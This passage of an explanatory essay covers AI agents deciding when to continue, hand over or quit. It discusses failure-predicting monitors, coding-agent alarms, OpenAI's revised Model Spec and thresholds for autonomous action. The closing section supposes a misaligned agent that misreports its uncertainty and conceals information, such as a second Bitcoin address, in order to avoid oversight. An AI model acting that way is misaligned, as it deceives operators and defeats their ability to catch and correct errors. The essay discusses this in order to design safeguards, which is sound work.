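This was common in their experiments. They stopped agents partway through household tasks in a simulator, then tested continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting, each from the same point. Where the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions, because it did not change the order of the cases. Training the same kind of predictor on the results of handing over, instead of on failure, cut the average loss relative to the best option from 0.51 to 0.09.

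They then tested this on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the model that took over. A monitor that intervened when it predicted failure handed over 48% of tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. The monitor trained on the results of interventions handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate. Despite the improvement, the system is still weak, since its overall score was only 0.03 higher than the score for quitting every task at the start. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer.

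Coding agents raise a similar problem. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) points out that an alarm can look accurate just because some software issues are hard for everyone, and recommends judging the alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. Runs with and without that action should get the same number of attempts, since a second try sometimes succeeds by luck.

A developer could collect the same kind of data for safety by replaying risky situations in a simulator and testing each response from the list above. This is harder for unfamiliar inputs, because the developer has to think of a situation before simulating it. But data on how well a response works may carry over to new situations better than knowledge of specific harms does. For example, whether a person can reverse a half-finished bank transfer doesn't depend on why the agent stopped.

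### What developers ask for

In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should also respect firm safety boundaries, consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, and be truthful about their uncertainty. A new passage in the spec explains how models should use earlier conversations and other context to work out what people want.

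Instead of listing more cases, developers can teach a model why a rule exists. The model may then extend the rule correctly to a case that no example covered, as Claude did when its training included reasons as well as good behaviour. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, notes that OpenAI's updated Model Spec resembles the constitution, a written set of principles that Anthropic uses to guide its own models. It also reports OpenAI's admission that its current models do not yet fully follow the updated Model Spec.

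Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that in many of the new examples several principles support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If that is right, they leave the same kind of gap as the clear kitchen worktop left for the robot, because they don't show which value should take priority when values conflict.

Good judgment also requires a threshold for acting without review, whether or not anyone writes it down. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano came from the same company, but the accuracy at which they began to act on their own differed by 38 points. An operator who knows what an error and a review cost in a particular job can state both in the instructions, and should then measure what the model does. Stating these costs helped GPT-5-mini even without extra reasoning.

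### Agents that would rather not ask

All of these responses rely on the agent to report its uncertainty honestly, or on a monitor to infer it from signals the agent isn't trying to control. Plaut, who supervised the quitting experiment, concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. For example, an agent that wanted to send the Bitcoin to the wrong address would not mention that there were two addresses.

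Plaut answers that asking for help is meant to be part of training, not a way to catch a misaligned agent after release. A developer would try to train an agent that is unsure of its true objective and so has its own reason to ask for help. If that fails, neither the agent's questions nor its silence is reliable evidence, and the operator needs safeguards that don't depend on its cooperation, such as limits on what it can do without approval.
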